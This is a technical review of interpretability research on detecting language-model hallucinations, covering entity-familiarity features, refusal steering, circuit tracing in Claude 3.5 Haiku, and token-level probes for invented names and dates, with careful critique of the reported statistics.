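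The best features for marking known and unknown entities were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off after about the ninth layer of Gemma 2 2B. One known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern across layers in Llama 3.1 8B, using autoencoders from a different research group.

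They also tested the features on 283 songs released after August 2024, which should not have been in the models' training data. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and gives the minimum number of songs on which both features are inactive.

| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active | Neither active, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
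| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 10.6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But when used to judge individual songs, the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B misses nearly half of those it should flag as unknown. Some of the missed songs may share titles with older songs.

Ferrando and colleagues considered whether the features only track how predictable a name's tokens are, as "Jordan" is after "Michael". On general web text, the correlation between a feature's strength and the probability the model had given to the token was never above 0.067, which they call negligible. But a feature that is active on only 0.6 per cent of tokens cannot correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an on–off feature that came on only for perfectly predicted tokens would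 have a correlation of just 0.13. The 0.067, for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, is about half that maximum, so it looks less negligible. The same model's unknown-entity feature had a correlation of zero, so predictability is unlikely to explain everything. A comparison restricted to names would have been a better test.

### Steering a model towards refusal or invention

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers fine-tune it into a chat model, and part of that training teaches it to decline questions it cannot answer. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base models and tested them in the chat versions. They asked each chat model samples of 100 questions about unknown names and counted the replies that contained common phrases for saying it lacked information.

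| Change to the chat model | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add the unknown-entity direction | almost 100% refusals for all four types of name | more refusals |
| Add the known-entity direction | slightly fewer refusals | no drop in refusals |
| Prevent the model from writing along the unknown-entity direction | far fewer refusals | fewer refusals |

Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern as the smaller Gemma, with weaker effects. The transfer from base to chat model suggests that fine-tuning linked refusal to a familiarity signal the model had already learned in pretraining.

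The most dramatic result, in the first row, came from adding a very large vector. The researchers set α between 400 and 550, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state. They tested different strengths by asking Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At 400 it replied that it could find no information about him, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and above 1,000 it produced garbled fragments. Steering this strong shows what the direction can do, but is weaker evidence of what it does at its normal strength.

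The third row is better evidence on that point because the researchers added nothing to the hidden state. They altered every matrix that writes to it so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the unmodified model must have been using that direction, or something that overlaps with it, when it refused.

The paper's abstract says the effect works in both directions, making models refuse questions about known names and invent facts about unknown ones. The evidence for these two claims is uneven. Gemma's near-total refusal rate is for unknown names, where declining is the right response. For famous names, the paper gives refusal counts only for Llama and shows sample replies from Gemma, such as a refusal to answer about a well-known basketball player. The evidence for invention is also mainly an example. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer about a non-existent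 player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added. Over the full samples, adding that direction lowered refusals only slightly in Gemma and not at all in Llama.

The results were similar but weaker when Gemma 2 2B was asked a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a given name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names. Adding the unknown-entity direction to familiar names weakened that preference, and adding the known-entity direction to unfamiliar names strengthened it slightly.

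The features also affect the attention heads that recall facts. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a few in the upper layers of Gemma 2 2B retrieve facts about a named entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads raised the probability of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two teams he played for, and another raised the probability of "NBA" and "basketball". These heads put more weight on known names than on unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name lowered the weight, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name raised it.

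Large disturbances can change attention whatever their direction, so the researchers repeated the test at lower strengths and compared each feature with ten random ones. The known-entity feature raised attention to the name significantly more than the random feature did in all 10 comparisons for each Gemma model and in 7 of 10 for Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it more in 9 of 10 for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama, but in only 1 of 10 for Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-highest-scoring unknown-entity feature did so in 9 of 10. The effect is therefore fairly general, but the highest-scoring feature does not always have the most influence.

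### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They built a stand-in for the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons in its processing layers. This let them trace which features raised or lowered which others for a given prompt and output token. The stand-in only approximates the real model, so they treated each traced path as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding features in Claude itself.

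Michael Batkin is a made-up person. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a system that completes text. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the trace of that apology, features that respond to any exchange between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. A second group, for unknown names, also makes an apology more likely. Features for names in general activate this second group, so a name apparently counts as unknown until something in the model marks it as familiar. The word "sport" promotes the names of sports, but too weakly to outweigh the apology.

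The question about Michael Jordan has the same format and also contains the word "sport", but features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" groups, so the model answers "Basketball" instead of apologising. So this model refuses by default unless it recognises the name.

Most of the interventions supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

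Strengthening the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt unexpectedly failed to produce a refusal. Changes to the features also had little effect unless they were large compared with the features' normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues also needed very large changes, so neither study shows much about how much small natural variations in these features affect a reply.

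### A familiar name and an unknown answer

The same circuit can allow a wrong answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Claude declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher.

For Batson, the "known answer" features were inactive, and activating them made the model invent a paper. For Karpathy, several of them were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer, so the familiarity of Karpathy's name had helped prevent a refusal that would have been correct.

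Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains such errors as cases where the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example does not quite fit that description, because the model also associated him with deep learning, which made its guess plausible. It lacked the specific fact needed to answer the question, and its familiarity with him did not indicate that this fact was missing.

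Lindsey and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a plausible guess based on who is mentioned. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Even then, it captures a small fraction of what the model computes. By Anthropic's account, a person needs a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt of only tens of words, so the method is too slow for checking live queries. A monitor could read a few features that the method had already identified, but it would still have the problem seen with Karpathy, whose name the model recognized without knowing the answer. The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so a suitable cut-off might have separated the two, but two names are far too few to set one.

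### Features that predict wrong answers

Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors. They used chat models, removed every question the model declined to answer, and read the hidden state at a marker that follows the question and opens the model's turn. For each feature, they computed a t-statistic, the difference between its average strength before right answers and before wrong ones, divided by the uncertainty in that difference. As before, they ranked features by their worst result across types of name.

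The best feature in Gemma 2B IT, a chat model that predates Gemma 2, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. The test covered films, cities and songs but not players, because the model declined to answer almost every question about them. In general text, the feature responds to passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Gemma 2 9B IT also has features that show a similar separation between correct answers and errors.

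An AUROC of 0.732 is respectable for a single feature that anyone can look up and interpret, but it is well below the roughly 0.90 that Tamoyan and colleagues' linear probes reached on an easier task. Ferrando and colleagues did not train a probe on the whole hidden state for the same questions, so it is unknown how much predictive performance is lost by using only one feature. The 0.732 also appears to pool the three types of name, so part of it could come from telling songs and cities apart.

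Chen and colleagues used a hundred features at once in Gemma-2-9B. They chose the features in two steps, the first of which was to find the layers where right and wrong answers diverge. They averaged the feature strengths over all factual answers and measured each answer's squared distance from that average. The gap in this distance between wrong and right answers began to grow at layer 23 of 42 and was about 20 times larger by layer 35. They compare this growth to a phase transition in physics. Some of it may just be a change of scale, because hidden states usually get larger towards the later layers and squared distances grow with them.

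Within those layers, they scored every feature by how directly it favours the wrong answer:

C = a d·(u_wrong − u_right),

where a is the feature's strength, d its direction, and u the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score for a given output token. A positive C means that the feature raises the wrong token relative to the right one. They kept the 100 features with the largest scores over the training data and fitted a logistic regression to their strengths. Computing C requires the right answer, but only during training.

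They trained the classifier on HaluEval questions and tested it on held-out HaluEval questions and on TriviaQA.

| Method | AUROC on HaluEval | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE, 100 features from 13 layers | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope, here a small neural network on six layers | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA, here a linear probe on one layer | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 |

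The lead on HaluEval is large, but the baselines may have been weak. HaloScope's network took 21,504 numbers per answer as input but had only 1,260 training examples. The comparison includes neither a logistic regression with a tuned penalty on the same 13 layers nor a classifier trained on the text alone.

On TriviaQA, HalluSAE's lead over HaloScope is 0.015. That is smaller than the 0.036 difference between the two AUROCs the paper reports for HalluSAE on unfamiliar data, 0.804 in the main text and 0.840 in an appendix. The main text and the appendix also give different training set sizes, 1,440 and 1,260. The paper therefore offers little evidence that sparse features transfer better than ordinary hidden states.

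Chen and colleagues call their features causal. Their score C tracks a real, direct path from a feature to the output, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature, and calculating it doesn't involve changing anything in the model. They mention interventions on the features as a promising direction. Until someone steers or removes these features and sees the errors change, the evidence for a causal role is a correlation and a plausible path to the output.

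One feature was most active when the model wrongly gave 1993 as a year. Another was active when the model swapped one celebrity for another, such as Tolkien for Rowling or Jobs for Gates. Both people in each pair are famous, so a feature that marks names as known would not flag the error.

### What steering evidence adds for a single query

The steering experiments show that certain features influence whether the model answers at all, but an operator deciding whether to trust an answer needs a signal that tracks whether it is correct. A feature could control every refusal and still mark a particular name incorrectly as known or unknown. It could also mark the name correctly without indicating whether the model's answer about that entity is correct.

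An unknown-entity feature can become less useful as a warning of wrong answers because it influences refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model receives 1,000 questions, 500 of them about unfamiliar names. The feature is active on 400 of those 500 and on none of the others, and the model declines whenever it is active. The model answers the remaining 600 questions, including 100 about unfamiliar names. The feature was inactive for all 600, so it cannot separate those 100 from the rest.

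Real models sometimes answer questions about entities unknown to them, as Gemma 2 2B did when it gave a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst. A monitor might catch such cases. Ferrando and colleagues measured the AUROC of 0.732 only on questions the model had answered, so some warning signs remain after refusals are excluded. Tests of a known-entity feature as a monitor should also exclude refusals, or they will count errors the model had already avoided as successes for the monitor.

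Causal evidence is more useful for judging whether a signal is an artifact of the test questions. Removing the unknown-entity direction changed the model's refusals, which there would be little reason to expect if the direction reflected only the dataset's wording. The feature is therefore more likely to keep its meaning on new questions, although it can still miss many unfamiliar names, as it did with songs released after August 2024.

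An operator can also use steering to push a model towards declining when it would otherwise guess. Steering on every query would suppress right answers along with wrong ones, so the operator would still need a separate prediction of correctness to decide when to steer.

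## Wrong answers that the model recalls as if they were right

Some wrong answers draw on a real association. When Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write, for example, it chose a paper from his field. A made-up answer about a complete stranger has no such association behind it. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that this difference largely determines whether a detector can catch an error. They claim that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject of the question, so a misleading association from training produces much the same hidden states as a fact does.

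### Errors that depend on the subject and errors that don't

The researchers turned Wikidata facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth into unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of … is". They left out locations because a city and its country can both be acceptable answers, and citizenship because it can often be guessed from a name. They used only facts about people because other subjects, such as songs, often share a title. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 each completed 12,293 sentences, always choosing the most probable token. Software compared each completion with Wikidata's answer, and where the two didn't match, Qwen2.5-14B judged whether the completion was still right.

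They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. For every sentence, they blocked the model's attention to the tokens of the name and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2.

P is a token's probability in the normal run, Q is its probability with the name blocked, and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the two runs have no possible token in common. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for the model's right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

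The table shows the calculation for one error of each kind, using invented probabilities. Neither sentence uses any of the four relations, but the calculation is the same. Cheang and colleagues use Brenda Johnston as an example of a person the model has learned nothing about.

| Sentence | Normal run | Name blocked | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is" | Sydney 0.70, Canberra 0.25, other 0.05 | Sydney 0.02, Canberra 0.01, other 0.97 | 0.53 |
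| "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" | Portland 0.20, Chicago 0.10, other 0.70 | Portland 0.15, Chicago 0.12, other 0.73 | 0.002 |

The Sydney error came from an association with the country, because nothing else in the prompt leads the model to Sydney once the word "Australia" is removed. Removing Johnston's name hardly changes the model's guess of Portland, which was only a plausible American city. If right answers averaged 0.40, Sydney would count as an associated error and Portland as an unassociated one.

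Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 16 per cent of its mistakes. The share was much higher for famous people, with fame measured by monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page. For the least viewed people, 1 per cent of completions were associated errors and 94 per cent were unassociated errors. For the most viewed, the figures were 14 and 34 per cent. Cheang and colleagues infer that associated errors could be a substantial part of what users encounter if they mostly ask about well-known subjects. This is plausible, although unassociated errors were still more than twice as common even for the most viewed people.

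### Tracing how the answer forms

Earlier research had divided factual recall into three steps. The early layers gather attributes at the tokens of the subject's name, attention in the middle layers carries them to the last token, and the upper layers select the attribute that completes the sentence. Cheang and colleagues disturbed each step in turn by corrupting the hidden states of the name, blocking attention from the last token to the name over five layers at a time, and corrupting the hidden state of the last token. Each disturbance affected associated errors and right answers in much the same layers, but had much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

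Some of this similarity follows from the sorting. The researchers acknowledge that blocking attention was bound to have a large effect on associated errors, because they had used that test to select them. They offer the other two disturbances as independent support, but corrupting the name is not very independent of blocking attention. Information at the name can reach the last token only through attention, so an answer that changes when they block the attention will usually change when they corrupt the name.

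The hidden states provide less circular evidence. At the name, they were about as large for associated errors as for right answers, and about 5 per cent smaller for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. At the last token, the researchers compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two states that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For right answers, the average similarity fell from about 0.9 in the early layers to about 0.2 by layer 25, as information about each person made the states more distinct. The similarity fell in the same way for associated errors. For unassociated errors it fell only to about 0.5, presumably because those states still mostly reflected the shared wording of the sentences.

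In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states at layer 25, unassociated errors form a separate cluster, while associated errors are scattered among the right answers. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and 1 for well-separated ones, was 0.40 for unassociated errors against right answers and 0.002 for associated ones. But such plots and coefficients mainly reflect the largest differences between hidden states. Lee and colleagues' direction separated right from wrong answers quite well even though it accounted for very little of the variation. Overlap in a plot therefore doesn't rule out a usable signal, and finding one requires training a classifier.

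### Detectors tested on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained three probes on 1,000 right answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried simpler scores that need no hidden states. The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3-8B.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
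| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Popularity does well in the first column even though it uses only page views. On this dataset, whether the person is famous is much of the information a detector needs to catch unassociated errors, and a known-entity feature would pick up the same information. Fame doesn't help in the second column. The probes' AUROC was about 0.8 on a mixture of the two kinds of error, but that single figure doesn't show how much worse the detector is on mistakes about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds separately.

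Training the model to decline had the same problem. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had got right. On new questions, it then refused 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5 per cent it refused of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors only to 33 per cent.

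### Misleading correlations planted in the training data

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which associations their models had learned, whereas Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted the associations themselves in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They controlled how strongly a surname predicted an attribute, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Each person received the attribute assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and a random one otherwise. If ρ is 0.9 and there are 100 possible cities, a person comes from the city assigned to their surname with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.901. If ρ is 0, the surname doesn't help predict the city.

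The researchers trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about half of these people and kept the rest for testing. Their detectors used token probabilities, the entropy of the model's predictions, attention patterns, and a linear probe on the hidden states. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most detectors were unreliable at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model, about the invented people.

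Refusal training didn't help much either. The researchers added training questions about unseen people, with "I don't know" as the answer, and gave the unseen people in the test the same mix of names as the known people. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unseen people and also answered fewer questions about known people correctly. The second effect is puzzling, since a strong correlation makes attributes easier to guess. Perhaps the models also refused some questions about people they had learned about. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, but the largest had only 1 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence for the claim that scaling up doesn't fix such errors.

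A confident guess based on a strong correlation is also usually right. With ρ at 0.9, a model that guesses from the surname alone gives the correct linked attribute for about nine strangers in ten, yet the refusal test accepts only "I don't know". A mathematical argument in the same paper has a similar limitation. It proves that certain regression methods become confident about unseen inputs in a region where 99 per cent of the labels follow a pattern. No confidence threshold below 0.98 would filter out those predictions, but about 99 per cent of them would be correct. The proof shows that confidence can't separate memorised facts from well-founded guesses, which is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones. When the model is wrong about someone who doesn't fit the pattern, such as a Petrov born in Lisbon, its confidence doesn't reveal the error.

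Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a stand-in for ρ, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the entities in the question and those in the model's answer, and divided by the number that mention either. If 200 articles mention one, 300 mention the other and 100 mention both, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25. As overlap rose, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 stated higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often over ten runs. The researchers couldn't access those models' hidden states, but they ran probes on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On these two models, all the detectors, including the probes, got worse as overlap rose, and most did barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap.

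Overlap only roughly measures misleading correlation, because true facts also link things that often appear together. Higher confidence at high overlap may be partly justified for this reason. The decline in detection is harder to explain by true associations, and it agrees with Cheang and colleagues' results on models from different families.

### Models that play a character

The prompt can also make a probe classify a falsehood as true. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labelled 41 to 89 per cent of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent normally, and the readings of truth probes shifted with the answers. Removing the directions that the probes read reduced the effect by at most 13 per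 cent, so the persona must have changed the answers mainly by other means. Ghosh posted the results on the forum LessWrong in November and is fairly confident of the effect in at least four model families, but is less certain of the mechanism and tested only linear probes.

Five months earlier, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had found much smaller shifts when Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B played historical figures such as Darwin. They scored falsehoods that each figure would have believed, with the average false statement set at 0 and the average true one at 1. Fine-tuning Llama on answers in character raised these scores by only 0.05, while fine-tuning that makes a model broadly misaligned raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The two studies used different personas and statements, so it is unclear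 how far an ordinary persona prompt disturbs a probe. An operator whose system prompt assigns the model a character should test the probe with that prompt.

### How much a supervised probe adds

Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, while the answer's probability scored 0.49. If hidden states reflected only recall, the probe should have done little better than guessing. Tan and colleagues' correctness probes also caught many errors that the model repeated in every sample, and Phillips and colleagues found that a correctness probe helped detect confident errors that entropy had missed.

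The 0.69 is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers chose the errors. Every associated error has a divergence above the average for right answers, while the right answers lie on both sides of that average. If half of the right answers lie below it, a score that treats higher divergence as a sign of error would separate all of those from the errors and do about as well as chance on the other half, for an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A probe trained on these examples could therefore reach 0.69 by detecting part of the difference in divergence, with no information about truth. The same rule would be misleading in ordinary use, because most errors in this dataset depend less on the subject than the average right answer does. A fairer test would compare associated errors only with right answers whose divergence is also above average.

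Tan and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because, on these repeated errors, their probes did better than semantic entropy would even if its ranking were reversed, and the probes were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Hidden states therefore seem to carry some information about correctness beyond how firmly the model recalls an answer. Cheang and colleagues overstate their case if they mean that hidden states carry no such information, but they are right that detection gets much worse on these errors.

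An AUROC near 0.7 is of limited use to an operator. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, detection with a cut-off of 0.5 caught 60 per cent of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of right answers. Of 100 completions about the most viewed people, 52 were right and 14 were associated errors. Leaving aside the other 34, an operator who withheld the flagged answers would release about 35 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The error rate would fall from 21 to 14 per cent, but about a third of the right answers would be withheld. Cheang and colleagues recommend adding retrieval or a separate fact-checker, which could catch an answer like "Sydney" by comparing it with a source.

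## Flagging invented names and claims in long answers

Most of the detectors described so far give a whole answer a single score. That suits an answer containing one fact, but a page about a disease or a court case may contain forty claims. If each claim independently has a 97 per cent chance of being correct, all forty will be correct only 30 per cent of the time. A perfect detector of pages with errors would therefore flag 70 per cent of pages, and an operator who withheld a flagged page would discard about 38 correct claims to avoid one or two wrong ones.

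In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B-IT write detailed answers to factual questions. An average answer contained 65 checkable details, and a fact-checking model judged about 15 of them wrong. If a single error made the whole answer wrong, nearly every answer would count as wrong, and the label would carry almost no information. Scoring each sentence is better, but *FactSelfCheck* (2025) argues that even sentences are too coarse, partly because whether a sentence is true can depend on the ones before it.

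### Labels for single names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token while the model is writing. The probes flag false entities, where an entity is a specific detail such as a name, date, quantity or citation. Earlier fact-checking systems split a finished answer into claims and looked each one up. One sentence can produce dozens of claims that each need several searches, and because these systems reword the claims, their verdicts no longer match particular tokens. An entity is a stretch of the original text, so its label can be applied to all its tokens.

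To get answers with many invented details, the researchers asked five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to write about science, medicine, history, well-known people and famous court cases, with as many names, numbers and dates as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and marked each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can carry the same label as an invented one. They trained the probes for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on about 25,000 labelled answers, 3,000 of them short answers to trivia questions.

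The simplest detector is a linear probe 95 per cent of the way through the layers, which gives each token a probability p of belonging to a hallucinated entity. Training it on token labels alone causes a problem, because in a wrong detail such as "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is false. The researchers therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, highest p in s).

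The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p for a hallucinated item (y = 1) and −ln(1 − p) for any other (y = 0). The first sum runs over all tokens i, with a weight c of 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over the entities s and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from every token to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

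For example, the probe might give the four tokens of "born in 2002" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the date is wrong, the token penalties before weighting add up to 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, nearly all of it from tokens that contain no error. The entity penalty is only 0.11, because one token scored high. If the date is right, the entity penalty is −ln 0.1 = 2.30, because a single high score is enough to cause a false alarm.

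A second kind of probe also changes the language model, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to one of the model's weight matrices, so that W becomes W + BA. Training adjusts B and A together with the probe, which makes the hidden states better suited to detection but may also change how the model writes. With the light constraint that Obeso and colleagues used in most experiments, GPT-4.1 chose the adapted Llama-3.1-8B over the original in only 34 per cent of comparisons. A stronger penalty on changes in the model's next-token probabilities raised this to 53 per cent and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890, so there is little reason to use the lighter constraint.

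### How many invented details the probes catch

The table gives each method's AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. The percentage beside it is the share of hallucinated entities (wrong answers in the last two rows) that the method catches when it wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714, 39% | 0.867, 65% | 0.905, 72% |
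| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604, 26% | 0.873, 65% | 0.906, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810, 55% | 0.948, 86% | 0.983, 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.793, 40% | 0.864, 69% | 0.875, 65% |

The probes perform much better than the other methods on long answers, though the comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut each answer off just before an entity, had the model continue it ten times, and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning. After "She was born in", one continuation may give a year and another a town, so they differ in meaning even if both are correct. The same ambiguity affects token probability and token entropy, which also scored about 0.71 on LongFact. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that these two signals alone cannot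 reliably beat guessing. Asking the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination worked fairly well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, but reached only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

The TriviaQA row overstates how well every method works, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right on all five tries or wrong on all five. On the smaller Llama, plain token entropy beat the linear probe on these questions, 0.938 to 0.918.

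A 72 per cent catch rate is more useful when more of the details are wrong. In an answer with 30 correct entities and 10 invented ones, the probe with adapters would flag about seven of the invented ones and three of the correct ones. A reader who checked only the flagged entities would miss about three errors. In an answer with 38 correct entities and two invented ones, the probe would flag one or two invented ones and about four correct ones, so most flags would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues consider this level of detection too unreliable for production use.

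### Medicine, mathematics and other models

The medical result shows transfer only to a new style of question. The training data contained no HealthBench prompts, and the AUROC did not fall at all on them, but the training questions did cover medicine and the labels came from the same annotation method.

Mathematical solutions have no entities to score, so the researchers took the highest token score in the whole solution and tested whether it predicted a wrong final answer. It did so with an AUROC of 0.864, which is surprisingly high for a linear probe trained on names and dates, and they suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness. Solution length could also explain much of this result. A longer solution has more token scores, so its highest score tends to be higher, and it would also be wrong more often because harder problems need longer solutions. The researchers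 report no control for length, and Subhnil and colleagues found that features of the written reasoning alone predicted errors in mathematics almost as well as a probe did.

Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the other way around. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia, while probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Short answers take much less work to label, but an operator who needs to monitor long answers still needs labels for long answers.

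A probe trained on one model's answers also worked on text from the others, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04. When the monitoring model reads another model's text, it acts as an observer, as in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments, so little of the signal can be specific to the model that wrote the text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as on Mistral's own, so labelled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. Larger monitors did better on text from every model, and text from larger models was harder to check. Both results are expected if the monitor compares the text with its own knowledge, although the larger monitors also had more adapter parameters.

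### Mistakes in the labels

Claude supplied both the training labels and the test labels for long answers, so its mistakes affect both training and evaluation. One person checked 50 entities and agreed with 84 per cent of the labels. For a larger check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. Claude detected 80.6 per cent of them and wrongly marked 15.8 per cent of the unaltered entities as hallucinated.

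Claude correctly labelled every planted error it picked out, but it failed to pick out the rest. If it picked out 100 entities from an answer and 25 were invented, at these rates it would label all 25 as hallucinated, along with about 12 of the 75 real ones, so about a third of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Such noise lowers the measured score of a probe that tracks the truth, but raises the score of one that has partly learned which true details are hard to confirm by searching, such as obscure citations. Relabelling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01, but two models from the same family probably make many of the same mistakes.

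The entities that Claude never picked out are missing from the test as well, so the 72 per cent is a share of the labelled inventions, and the share of all errors in an answer could be lower. The paper also gives no separate figure for confidently recalled errors, like the associated errors described by Cheang and colleagues, which were the hardest for probes to detect in short statements.

Some errors involve only real entities. For example, a scientist and an academy can both be real, but the claim that the academy elected her in 1946 can be false. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method was not designed for them.

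Han and colleagues score claims instead, which suits errors of this kind better. A helper model splits the finished answer into short claims, and a probe scores each claim using a hidden state from either the model that wrote the answer or a smaller one. An automatic fact-checker provides the training labels, but the trained probe runs without it. They report that the probe performs about as well as methods that sample many answers, although it needs only one. However, each answer requires an extra call to the helper model, and the probe can flag claims only after the answer is complete. Someone reviewing finished documents may not mind the delay, but an operator who wants to interrupt the model as it invents a citation needs a score for each token.

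### Four probes for training a model to correct itself

Prasad and colleagues went further and used probes to train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Checking every reward with a web search would be slow and expensive, so they used probes instead. They work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in showing that such signals are useful.

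| Probe | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | each token of the answer | whether the token belongs to the same entity as the one before it |
| Classification | the tokens of one entity | whether the entity is hallucinated |
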